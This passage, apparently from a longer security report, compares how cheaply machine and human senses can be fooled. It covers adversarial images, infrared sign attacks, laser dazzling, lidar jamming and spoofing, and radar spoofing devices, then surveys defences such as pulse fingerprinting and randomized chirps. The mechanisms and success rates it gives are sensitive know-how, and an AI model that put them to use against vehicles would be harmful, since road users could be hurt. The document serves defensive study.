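With $1.50 worth of tape, an attacker could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light, according to the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard University. A human driver would still recognise the sign. The $1.50 is only a marginal cost, since somebody first has to work out where the tape should go, and stickers with a similar purpose mostly failed on the production cars described earlier. But the wider claim that machine senses are cheaper to attack than human ones doesn't depend on tape. It rests on five premises:

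1. Machines respond to light and sound that people can't perceive.
2. Active sensors, such as radar and lidar, accept energy that an outsider sends them.
3. Manufacturers sell thousands of identical copies, which share any weakness.
4. An attacker can get hold of a copy and rehearse on it in private.
5. A model uses less context than a person does.

All five could be true even if people were just as easy to fool, so the comparison also needs evidence about human senses. In the Belfer Center's own historical example, the Allies set up inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais before the D-Day landings of 1944, and German analysts studying aerial photographs took them for a real army.

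### Signals that people can't perceive

Many cameras respond to near-infrared light, and the infrared attack on traffic signs described earlier needed less than $50 of equipment. Microphones can pick up ultrasound, and some also respond to flickering laser light, so a voice assistant may receive a command that nobody in the room hears.

Infrared light mainly gives the attacker concealment, because a passenger who sees a normal sign has no reason to take over from the car. But this advantage depends on the product, since some cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light. A machine can also keep working under an attack that would stop a human operator. For example, a drone with machine vision can fly on after jamming has cut its link to the pilot.

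An attacker who can edit an image file can also hide a change in visible light. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) started with a photograph of a Georgetown University building that a common classifier labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After many small changes to the pixels, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) measured how well people spot such changes when they are looking for them. Participants saw 25 clean images and 25 altered to mislead vision-language models, and labelled each as clean or altered. They caught 42% of the altered images when each pixel could change by up to 16 steps on a brightness scale of 256, and 27.4% when the limit was 8 steps. Random guessing would have caught half, so a human inspector would be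 a poor safeguard against this attack.

These attacks altered the image file directly, which someone attacking a car's camera from the roadside can't do. Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that slightly rotating or rescaling such an image usually restores the right answer. To work on a real camera at changing distances and angles, a pattern usually has to be strong enough for people to see, even if they don't understand its purpose.

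### Lasers in the cockpit

Every sensor, including the eye, accepts energy from outside. Active sensors such as lidar have an added weakness because an attacker can imitate their echoes, which isn't possible with human eyes because they don't send out a signal. But the lidar attacks that worked on the widest range of models flooded the sensor with light, and human eyes are vulnerable to that too. Low sun and oncoming headlights have a milder form of this effect on drivers.

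Laser strikes on aircraft are common enough to suggest that they are easy to carry out. Pilots reported 10,994 to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2025, 14% fewer than in 2024, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). Earlier annual counts range from 5,663 in 2018 to 13,304 in 2023, and the total for the ten years to 2025 is about 89,000. Some of the variation may come from changes in pilots' willingness to report.

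According to the FAA, a laser aimed at an aircraft near an airport can light up the entire flight deck and cause flash blindness in the pilot. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the pilot, build a copy to practise on or write software. A hand-held laser is an ordinary consumer product, whereas the equipment for the lidar road tests cost about $13,700.

However, the two attacks have different effects. The lidar attack hid a chosen pedestrian while the rest of the scene could look normal. A dazzled pilot knows at once that something is wrong, and may have a second pilot and instruments to help. The FAA's totals count strikes but don't show how often a crew lost control or broke off a landing. AVweb's *U.S. Laser Strikes Decline For Second Year* reports 337 related pilot injuries since 2010. Even if all of these happened in the last ten years, that would be fewer than four per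 thousand reported strikes.

The attacker also risks up to five years in a US federal prison and a $250,000 fine. Those may well be the largest part of the expected cost, and similar penalties could apply to someone who blinds a car's sensors.

### Can a computed pattern fool a person?

It is easy to dazzle people but harder to make them see the wrong thing. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether patterns that mislead machines also mislead people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave each of ten image classifiers a front layer that blurred pictures roughly as the human eye does. They then computed changes to the pictures that made the classifiers mistake, for example, cats for dogs or spiders for snakes. At 32 steps of brightness, the changes were visible but small enough that a person with plenty of time would still name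 the right animal. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels.

Any smudge on a picture might cause mistakes, so the experiment included two controls. In the first, the researchers turned the pattern upside down before adding it, so that it was equally strong but no longer fitted the picture. Most people made more mistakes with the pattern the right way up: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. In the second, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the label that the pattern favoured more often than chance would predict.

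The effect on people was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports that the patterns raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same patterns turned upside down. Two classifiers not used to design the patterns were wrong 57% to 89% of the time.

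Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of one photograph and said which looked more like a named object. In one version of the task, they might have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 steps, people chose the picture altered to look more like the named object on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that the team hadn't used to design the changes chose it on 85.3%.

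With that many participants, a two-point preference is unlikely to be chance. But in a separate test with single pictures, people made few errors in naming the object, even with changes of 16 steps. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a small bias could still matter if someone used it on millions of viewers, for example to make a politician look more trustworthy. They didn't test that, and a slight bias would rarely make a driver miss a stop sign.

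### Stronger patterns from robust models

Patterns affect people much more when researchers compute them with a *robust model*, a network trained on adversarial examples so that small changes no longer alter its answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Patterns from an ordinary network hardly affected the answers, while patterns of the same size from a robust network changed about 90% of them. When the researchers designed patterns to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing doesn't explain the result.

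The changes were fairly large, however. Each picture had 150,528 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers squared the change in each value, added up the squares and took the square root, and allowed a total of 30. The typical change in one value was then up to

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 20 steps on the 256-step scale. A pattern that strong can draw recognisable features of another animal. It is debatable whether people who then report the new animal have made a mistake, or whether the picture now partly shows that animal.

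The same doubt arises with smaller changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks limited to 8 steps, which researchers usually assume is too small a change to alter what a picture shows. After one such attack, both the classifier and most human observers mistook a house for a road. Some of the "successful attacks" in the machine-vision literature may therefore mislead people too.

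People may also recognise what misled a machine without being misled themselves. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, most of whom guessed which label a machine had given to an odd picture. In the first, people chose the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time. They conjectured that if a pattern is visible and works reliably on different systems, people will tend to see a resemblance to whatever the machine mistook it for. If so, an attacker would find it hard to make a sticker that works on the road and looks meaningless to passers-by.

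The evidence for this is weak, though it would be a useful safeguard. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that much of the agreement between people and machines came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell close to chance.

### What a better copy is worth

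Experiments on monkeys show most clearly how much an attacker gains from rehearsal, because researchers can record the brain's responses directly. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. They used each day's recordings to improve a computer model of those sites, then used the model to compute the next day's images.

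Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest image changes grew 2.7-fold, although the changes were no larger. Most of that gain presumably came from the better model. Attacks on people lack this kind of feedback, so the weak effects in the human experiments may be partly due to inaccurate models of human vision.

The 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive to small changes than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two robust networks. Guo and colleagues probably underestimated the sites' sensitivity because their model was imperfect. These results are evidence against the belief that biological vision is inherently much harder to disturb than machine vision. Recognition depends on many neurons together, so the results don't show that the monkey saw the wrong object.

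In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) changed images to shift the activity of about ten brain sites at once in a chosen direction. In six experiments on three monkeys, they recorded brain activity on one day, computed the image changes overnight and showed the new images the next day. The changes were nearly imperceptible to people, yet they shifted activity roughly two and a half times as strongly in the chosen direction as in unintended ones. The model had predicted an even larger shift.

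A copy can also seem accurate and still be poor for rehearsing an attack. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* compared an ordinary network with a robust one. Both predicted a monkey's responses to natural photographs about equally well, but the images they generated differed greatly in how well they could control those responses. Attackers of commercial cars face the same problem when a sticker works on several research models but fails on the car.

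An attacker who has an exact copy of the target can work quickly. Lohn's programs for the triceratops attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. They used the copy to calculate which way to change each pixel, information that an attacker can't get from a human volunteer. Lohn adds that an attacker with a similar model can often cause some error in the target, but needs more information to force a particular error.

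Testing finished images on people costs little. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, paid 64 people $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $256 before any platform fees. They got 10,080 usable judgments, at about two and a half cents each. Finding an image worth testing is the expensive part, and nobody can buy a working copy of a particular driver's visual system.

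### Weaker sight, easier access or identical copies?

The gap between people and machines could have three causes, each with a different remedy. Machine vision might be a weaker sense, which calls for better training. Attackers might have better access to it, which calls for more secrecy. Or an attack found on one machine might work on every identical copy, which calls for more variety.

Reznik and colleagues' experiment helps with the first two. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Ten people judged each picture by choosing between the same two labels. The table gives the share of individual answers that each source predicted correctly.

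| Source of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority of the other people who saw the picture | 85.0–86.8% |
| Four robust models, on pictures aimed at them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four models, on pictures aimed at other models | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, never targeted | 60.7–73.2% |

The results near 50% look worse for the models than they are. Each picture made two models give opposite answers, so a person always agreed with exactly one of them, and the models' average agreement with people had to be 50%. One model could still have agreed with people consistently, but none did. The difference between the second and third rows therefore doesn't measure how many percentage points an attacker gains from access to the target.

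The 17 further models are a fairer test of machine vision itself, because nobody had used them to design the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Easier access can't explain that 14-point gap. The models' vision differs from ours in some way, even after the training that made them resist small changes. But the experiment used human opinion as its standard, so people as a group could not be wrong. Reznik and colleagues also note that individual people might have hidden weaknesses that researchers can't easily search for.

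The evidence that machine senses are easier to fool than human ones is stronger for ordinary networks than for robustly trained ones. In the monkey study, ordinary networks were about ten times as sensitive as the brain sites, and in the 2023 human experiment, patterns designed to fool these networks had almost no effect on people. Robust training closes much of that gap, but a change still had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as a robust network's.

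Identical copies of a system make no single car easier to fool, but they let an attacker reuse a pattern on every car with the same software in similar conditions. Reuse works less well across different products. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that networks with similar robust training resembled one another fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.27 between those networks and monkey visual cortex. Yet Reznik and colleagues' 17 robust models agreed with each other on only 67.2% of judgments, no more than they agreed with people. The pictures in that test were meant to make such models disagree, so agreement on everyday scenes would be higher.

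In that experiment, people differed less from one another than the models did, so an image that misleads one person may well mislead many others. Veerabadran and colleagues found some images that influenced separate groups of people in the same direction. People's vulnerability to lasers is even more uniform. But people differ in where they are looking, what they expect and how much attention they are paying, and an attacker can't copy those conditions from one driver to the next.

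### How much does context help?

A person who sees a defaced sign at a junction can recognise it from its shape, its position and the behaviour of other drivers. The Belfer Center argues that a classifier has only the patterns it learned from its training images, so a few stray marks can fool it, whereas fooling an observer once took a field of convincing inflatable tanks.

That fairly describes an isolated classifier, but a car is a larger system. Lohn notes that a car whose camera misreads a stop sign could still stop because its lidar detects crossing traffic, or because its software predicts a sign at most junctions. Three of the four production cars tested earlier have a memory for signs, a simple form of context that makes hiding a sign harder. More context can also create a new weakness, as it did for the vision-language models that followed printed signs.

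People lose much of their advantage when they have little time or information. The German analysts had photographs but couldn't walk up to the tanks. Elsayed and colleagues' participants had less than a tenth of a second to look, and the same patterns generally didn't fool people who could look for longer. The researchers suggest that, given time, feedback connections in the brain may correct a first impression. They also suggest that people with more time may still be vulnerable, but to patterns that can't be found using networks without such connections. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a driver who glances at a sign is a less reliable standard of comparison than a volunteer who studies it on a screen.

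### Which costs are lower?

The premises affect different parts of the attacker's cost, and none of them makes machines cheaper to attack in every way.

| Premise | How far it holds | Effect on the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Machines respond to signals people can't perceive | True of many products, but filters can remove some of the signals | Lowers the risk of discovery |
| Active sensors accept outside energy | True, but a unique weakness only for false echoes, since eyes are easy to dazzle | Lowers the entry cost of spoofing if the pulses are predictable |
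| Identical copies share a weakness | True within one product and software version, much less so between products | Spreads the entry cost over many targets |
| Attackers can rehearse on a copy | Well supported, but a poor copy can mislead the attacker | Lowers the entry cost, most of all with an exact copy |
| Models use less context | True of single classifiers, uncertain for whole vehicles | Lowers the cost per success if more errors reach the vehicle's behaviour |

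The strongest reasons to think machines are cheaper to attack are that attackers can rehearse on a copy and that many systems are identical. Both result from how companies build and sell the systems. An attacker who only wants to blind the target has no clear reason to prefer a machine. If the attacker wants to cause a specific error without anyone noticing, a machine is probably cheaper to attack, provided that the attacker has a good copy of it and the rest of the system doesn't correct the error.

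None of these studies measured the effort and expense of attacking both a person and a machine doing the same job. A fair test would have human drivers and self-driving cars approach the same altered signs on the same road, and would count the attacker's development time and failed attempts for both.

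## Which anti-jamming methods carry over to lidar and radar?

An attacker gains much less from practicing on a copy of a sensor if the sensor changes its behavior unpredictably with each measurement. Military radios and radars use this method against jammers. Makers of lidars and car radars have begun to adopt it, though mainly to stop their products from interfering with one another.

An active sensor can keep its code secret more easily than a radio link can. Two radios must share a code in advance, and an enemy who captures one may get the code too. A lidar's transmitter and receiver are in the same box, so the lidar can choose a new random value for every pulse without sharing it with another device. The value needs to stay secret only until the echo returns, which takes about a microsecond for a target 150 metres away. However, anyone in front of the sensor can receive its signal and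 send back a copy.

| Method in radio and military radar | Counterpart in lidar and car radar | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | Timing randomization | Very little |
| Spread-spectrum coding | Pulse fingerprinting, coded radar waves | Range in lidar, new chips in radar |
| Frequency hopping | Randomly changing chirps | Bandwidth |
| Jamming detection | An alarm that makes the vehicle slow down | Unnecessary stops |

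### Varying the moment of firing

To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. With timing randomization, the lidar shifts each firing by a random amount. The lidar allows for the shift when it calculates distance, but the attacker can't. A shift of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by

$$\frac{c \times 10\ \text{ns}}{2} = 1.5\ \text{m}$$

Each point misses by a different amount, so a false car breaks up into scattered points.

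In their 2024 study of nine lidars, Sato and colleagues measured how much five models varied their timing, then simulated how this variation affected the detection of a false car injected by an attacker. Five detectors trained on the same data reported the car in 80% to 100% of cases without timing randomization, and in 16% to 34% on average with it. The effect depended heavily on the training data. Randomization cut one detector's rate from 88% to 10% when it was trained on data from the Apollo driving system, but the rate stayed at 100% when it was trained on another dataset.

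According to Sato and colleagues, timing randomization doesn't reduce a lidar's range or increase the risk to eyes, and it adds only a small delay. They recommend it for all future lidars. Nagata and colleagues also expect it to protect a vehicle's estimate of its position against injected points.

Timing randomization helps much less against jamming, because a flood of pulses works no matter when the lidar fires. Removal attacks succeeded 35% less often on average against a lidar with timing randomization than against the unprotected 2016 model, but other differences between the two products may explain part of the reduction. The advantage also disappeared in the simulated drives towards a stationary car described earlier. The table shows the number of crashes in ten runs at each distance.

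| Distance to the other car when jamming began | 2016 lidar, no protection | Lidar with timing randomization | Lidar with pulse fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 16 m | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 17 m | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 18–20 m | 10 | 10 | 0 |

### Marking the pulses

The lidar in the last column sends two pulses for each measurement and appears to recognise its own echoes by the interval between them, which is a very short code. An attacker's pulses pass the check only when two happen to arrive with the right spacing, so a flood of pulses corrupted only about 100 points.

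Fingerprinting reduced the success of removal attacks by an average of 63% compared with the 2016 lidar. Jamming still hid the car from one detector in up to 32% of cases. This was probably too intermittent to fool the tracker, which would explain why the simulated car never crashed.

Fingerprinting reduced the success of injection attacks by only 3%, because many detectors will report a car from 100 points alone, even though losing 100 of the 2,000 or so points on a nearby car hardly matters. Fingerprinting gave substantial protection only when the simulation let through as few as 10 false points. The 3% figure is close to a worst case for the defender, because the simulation placed every false point exactly where the attacker wanted it.

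### Why lidar codes have to be short

A longer code would let fewer false points through. A spread-spectrum radio can use a thousand chips per bit because its receiver adds up their energy before deciding what the bit was. But a lidar that checks the spacing of pulses has to detect each pulse separately, and eye-safety rules limit how much laser energy it can emit in a given time.

If the lidar sends $N$ pulses per measurement, each can have only $1/N$ of the power. The echo weakens with the square of distance, so the maximum range $r_N$ satisfies

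$$\frac{P/N}{r_N^2} = \frac{P}{r_1^2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r_N = \frac{r_1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $P$ is the power of a single pulse and $r_1$ the range with one pulse. A lidar that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. The extra pulses also add some delay. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for codes that get more variety from fewer pulses, or using a longer infrared wavelength that is less dangerous to the eye.

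Two pulses are enough for the original purpose of letting several lidars work close together. Another car's lidar isn't designed to match the code, but an attacker may try to match it, as Sato and colleagues did in their 2025 attack on fingerprinting lidars.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), from the same university group, describe a prototype chip designed to vary the strength of the two pulses as well as their spacing in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*. The lidar picks a new spacing and strength ratio for each measurement, and accepts a pair of pulses only if its spacing and ratio are close to those values. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio stays the same. If random attack pulses matched the spacing one time in 20 and the ratio one time in 10, and the two matches were independent, the pulses would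 pass both checks one time in 200.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, jamming ruined every measurement with the scheme off, but 73% survived with it on. The team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than live on the chip. The test didn't compare the scheme with spacing alone, so it doesn't show how much the second check adds. It also didn't include the 2025 attack on fingerprinting.

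The extra check needs little power. The chip's receiving circuits use 3.1 milliwatts per channel, 60% less than a recent unprotected design, because they digitise the signal only around each pulse. The paper gives no price. The prototype detected a bright target at up to 120 metres and a dark one at up to 50 metres, and the team attributes these limits to the test optics. Weakening one of the pulses presumably also reduces the range somewhat, since the lidar has to detect both.

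### Recovering the real echoes

A jammed lidar still receives the real echoes, though the attack pulses are usually stronger. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes a method for recovering the real echoes, similar to the way antenna arrays are used against radio jammers.

Many modern lidars fire several beams at once, each with its own receiver. The attacker's light spreads over the whole lidar, so every receiver records the attack pulses at the same moments. The real echoes arrive at different times because each beam hits a different surface. In principle, software can therefore remove the pulses that appear in every receiver at once.

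The researchers tried subtracting the average signal, but this recovered fewer than half of the points in simulated attacks because traces of the attack pulses remained. A neural network trained to recognise the pulses recovered 83% to 90%. The researchers then jammed a real lidar that they had built with a major supplier. With the network, a detector found 92% of the vehicles hidden by jamming in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests at up to about 30 kilometres an hour. They had no attack-free recordings of the driving scenes, so the detector might have missed some of the remaining 27% even without jamming.

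The method needs a complete record of the returning light, which most lidars discard once they have picked out the strongest pulse. It also needs a powerful processor, which the manufacturer has to provide in every vehicle. A high-end graphics card took about 32 milliseconds per scan, which is an acceptable delay because a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels only half a metre in that time. Running the network only when a simpler program detects jamming would save computing.

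### Lidars that recognise their own light

The lidars described so far measure the brightness of incoming light, whatever its source. A continuous-wave lidar, also called a *coherent* lidar, mixes the returning light with light from its own laser. According to *Understanding the physics of coherent LiDAR* (2020), the detector then responds only to light very close in frequency to that laser, which makes it virtually immune to sunlight. In the most common type, the laser's frequency rises steadily, like a car radar's chirp. The difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies is

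$$f = \gamma\,\tau$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the frequency rises and $\tau$ is the time the light takes to travel out and back.

Sources disagree about how well coherent lidars resist interference from other lidars. Piggott, Jiang and colleagues (2025), engineers at the robotaxi company Waymo, describe them as nearly immune in *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles*. *Coherent Optical Modems for Full-Wavefield Lidar* (2024) warns that the type whose frequency rises steadily is sensitive to interference from others of its kind. Both could be right, because an accidental frequency match is unlikely. Even lasers from the same batch can differ by more than 100 gigahertz, according to Rezaei, Hussein and Moazeni (2022) in *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption*. But an attacker could tune a laser to match.

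Rezaei and colleagues simulated such an attack because they had no suitable commercial lidar to test. The false signal was 19 dB stronger than the real echo and made an object 60 metres away appear 90 metres away. But they estimated that the attacker could control the false distance only to within about 27 metres, nearly as much as the 30-metre shift.

The simulated attacker couldn't match the chirp in the microsecond available, so it had to learn the chirp in one frame and use it in a later one. The proposed defence changes the chirp rate at random in every frame. A 20% change spread the false signal across many frequencies, so no false object appeared. With a 60% change, the lidar could keep its normal precision under attack if it used 3.2 times as much bandwidth. The researchers tested neither the attack nor the defence on hardware.

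Coherent lidar also has costs unrelated to security. Piggott and colleagues calculate that at long range it collects about a quarter as much returning light as a comparable pulsed lidar. It also needs a narrow beam, which makes fast scanning difficult. If the lidar turns at $\omega$ radians per second, then by the time light returns from a surface at distance $r$, the lidar is aiming at a spot on that surface

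$$\Delta x \approx \frac{2r^2\omega}{c}$$

to one side. At ten turns a second, a common speed for pulsed lidars, the offset is about 4 millimetres at 100 metres and 17 millimetres at 200 metres. The second figure is most of the width of a typical 2-centimetre beam, so little of the light reaches the detector. A coherent lidar instead has to hold its beam still for each measurement.

It also needs a total of several watts of laser power and specialised chips that manufacturers can't readily buy. The basic version can't separate two echoes from one beam, such as those from road spray and the car behind it. Piggott and colleagues give no prices, but they say reaching a reasonable price will require significant investment. For now, expense is probably a greater obstacle to this defence than any known attack is.

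### Changing a radar's chirps

A car radar's response to interference depends on how closely the interfering chirp matches its own. If both rise at the same rate, the interference can look like an echo and produce a false object. If the rates differ, its energy spreads out as noise. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) gives a formula for the ratio of signal to interference, in which the main terms are

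$$\frac{S}{I} \propto \frac{r^2}{d^4}\cdot\frac{G_p}{G_I}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target and $r$ the distance to the interfering radar. $G_p$ is the radar's processing gain, here a plain ratio rather than decibels. $G_I$ runs from 1 for a completely mismatched chirp to $G_p$ for a perfect match. The radar therefore gets the full benefit of its processing gain against a mismatched chirp and none against a perfect copy.

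If a radar changes its chirps at random, an attacker's false car turns into noise. Interference that doesn't match the chirps can still raise the background noise by tens of decibels and hide weak targets such as pedestrians. But nearby or strongly reflecting targets remain visible because their echoes are stronger than the noise, as in burn-through.

Keeping a radar's chirp settings secret offers little protection if they never change. *Who is in Control?* (2020) assumed that an attacker would know the settings from the type of radar. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (Graff and Humphreys, 2023) showed in simulation that an outsider could estimate and follow the settings, although it called this difficult. A later system, MadRadar, did this in real time. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), MadRadar estimated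 an unknown radar's settings from its signal alone, then added false objects, removed real ones and made others appear to move.

*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reported over-the-air attacks that made automotive-grade radars detect false objects and miss real ones. It urged manufacturers to consider countermeasures such as random frequency hopping "as a matter of urgency".

*BlueFMCW* (Moon, Park and Kim, 2020) describes a radar that hops between frequencies at random. Software then joins the pieces of signal so that the radar doesn't lose resolution. In simulation, the design reduced both accidental interference and spoofing. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods in simulated traffic where every vehicle has a radar. Changing frequency with each chirp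 worked best, but only if the radars had enough bandwidth, which also limits frequency-hopping radios. The study covered accidental interference, a weaker test than a deliberate attack.

Engineers can also put a code on the radar wave. *Designing Interference-Immune Doppler-Tolerant Waveforms for Automotive Radar Applications* (2022) considers coded radar promising because designers have already used most of the ways to vary an ordinary chirp. But *CFAR-Based Interference Mitigation for FMCW Automotive Radar Systems* (2021) warns that the interference still raises the noise and can hide weak targets. Adding a code to the chirps also requires a radar design that existing chips can't easily support, so a manufacturer would probably have to replace the radar rather than update its software.

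None of these methods deals well with an attacker who returns the radar's own signal. Vennam, Jain and colleagues built a device called mmSpoof that alters the signal and reflects it back. It doesn't have to synchronise with the radar, because the reflection already contains whatever chirp the radar chose. They describe it as resilient to various countermeasures, and *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* reports that it worked on commercial car radars at more than 100 metres. Random chirps therefore make it harder to generate a false signal, but they may do little to stop an attacker who reflects the real one.

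### Testing for an attacker

A sensor that can't reject a false signal may still detect it. Computers often check each other's identity by sending a random challenge that only the genuine partner can answer. PyCRA, a method proposed in 2015, applies this idea to active sensors. The sensor changes or interrupts its signal at random moments, and a real echo changes with it. An attacker who doesn't expect the interruption keeps transmitting, which reveals the attack.

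*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) reports that its method reliably detected attacks on magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and also detected eavesdropping on radio identification tags. None of its three case studies included lidar or car radar.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) found in *Sampling Race* that an attacker can evade the method by reacting to an interruption before the receiver takes its next sample, because a digital receiver samples its input only at intervals. They concluded that no effective, robust and generalisable defence against active-sensor spoofing existed at the time. The defender can sample faster, but has to pay for faster electronics in every sensor, while the attacker needs only one fast device.

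The method could still be useful against jamming. A flood of pulses continues whether or not the lidar fires, so strong "echoes" after an occasional skipped pulse would suggest an attack. A lidar that skipped one pulse in a hundred would lose 1% of its points. Other lidars nearby could also trigger the test, so it would need to ignore occasional stray pulses.

### From an alarm to a slower car

Lidar jamming is hard to disguise because, as Sato and colleagues note, it leaves a scatter of random points that seldom occurs in normal driving. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues developed a detector for lidar attacks in *From Lab to Road* (2025). According to Nonaka and colleagues, the detector looks for the attack's frequency pattern in the raw timing data. Nagata and colleagues' localization software suppresses the sudden position errors that spoofing causes, but they found it hard to choose the right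 settings for an unfamiliar route.

An alarm helps only if the vehicle responds in time. Suppose a car at 60 kilometres an hour takes half a second to detect jamming and start braking, and travels about 8 metres in that time. With the 20-metre braking distance from the 2025 road study, it would stop within about 28 metres. The attack in that study began about 100 metres before the pedestrian, so even gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time, after about 78 metres including the first 8.

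This response would protect the pedestrian, but it would also let an attacker stop traffic without creating a convincing false object. False alarms would also stop traffic, and a sudden stop on a fast road is dangerous. The car could slow down instead of stopping if its other sensors still gave it a reliable view of the road.

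## What can protect a camera, which sends out no signal of its own?

A car with a jammed lidar has to rely more on its cameras, but the methods that protect lidar and radar don't work for cameras. Timing randomization, pulse fingerprinting and random chirps all help a sensor recognise its own echo, and a camera sends out no signal to produce one. The light a camera records carries no code, so the camera has no processing gain, and it can't expose an attacker by skipping a pulse. Designers can still restrict the light that reaches the sensor, compare several images, or make the model harder to fool.

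### Filters and exposure times

A filter that blocks infrared light works very well against infrared attacks. Kühr and colleagues photographed a traffic sign carrying their infrared display with and without such a filter, using the same image sensor. Two classifiers misread the sign in every unfiltered image and read it correctly in every filtered one.

An attacker can get around the filter by using light that the camera needs. Kühr and colleagues built a visible-light version of the display, and its blue, cyan and magenta circles caused errors in every image of a stop sign at 5 to 20 metres. But people can see that light too, so the filter at least makes the attack harder to hide.

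Filters also have drawbacks. Zimmer and colleagues point out that infrared light helps cameras detect lane markings, and that fitting filters to every camera would be a noticeable expense for a carmaker that sells hundreds of thousands of cars a year. They tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the signs instead, but the film made the signs much harder to recognise in ordinary light.

Even without a filter, software can look for traces of infrared light in an image. Kühr and colleagues wrote a program that checks for unusual colours around very bright areas. It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images and caught 55% to 99% of the attacked images, depending on the test. The program relies on one sensor's response to infrared, and the tests didn't include an attacker who was trying to evade the program.

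Many cameras have a *rolling shutter*, which exposes the image one row at a time, so an attacker's flickering light can disturb some rows but not others, as *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) explains. A *global shutter*, described in *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), exposes all the rows at once, which should remove this weakness. Randomly varying the exposure would be the closest a camera could come to timing randomization, because the attacker couldn't predict when each row would be exposed.

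Short exposures help too, because they end before Kühr and colleagues' display can complete its pattern, but a camera can't use them in the dark. Exposure time makes no difference against a printed sticker, because the sticker's pattern doesn't change.

### Several cameras and successive images

A light aimed at one lens may miss a second camera, but a sticker on a sign can mislead every camera that sees it. Cameras of different types would make a better check than identical ones. If one camera had an infrared filter and its neighbour didn't, a sign that looked different in their images would suggest an infrared attack, and the unfiltered camera would preserve the car's night vision. The manufacturer would have to pay for the extra camera and computing. A lidar or radar could provide a more independent check.

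A single camera can also combine successive images, much as a spread-spectrum receiver adds up many chips. This works well if the errors are unrelated. A model that misreads 30% of images at random would misread a majority of nine images only about 10% of the time. But a sticker or display tends to cause the same error in image after image, so combining images strengthens the false signal along with the real one.

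In a driving test, Kühr and colleagues approached a speed-limit sign five times, from 30 metres away at no more than 10 km/h, and gave the images to seven models. Five of the models misread most of the images in every run, so a majority vote over the whole approach would have given the wrong answer for those models.

Correct readings may also come too late. In a stationary test with the same portable display, one model misread every image at 10, 15 and 20 metres but none at 5 metres. A car at 30 km/h covers the last 5 metres in 0.6 seconds. Comparing images is therefore more useful against brief attacks, such as a flash of light, than against an object that stays beside the road.

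### Training on attacks

*Adversarial training* is the method behind the robust models described earlier. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for

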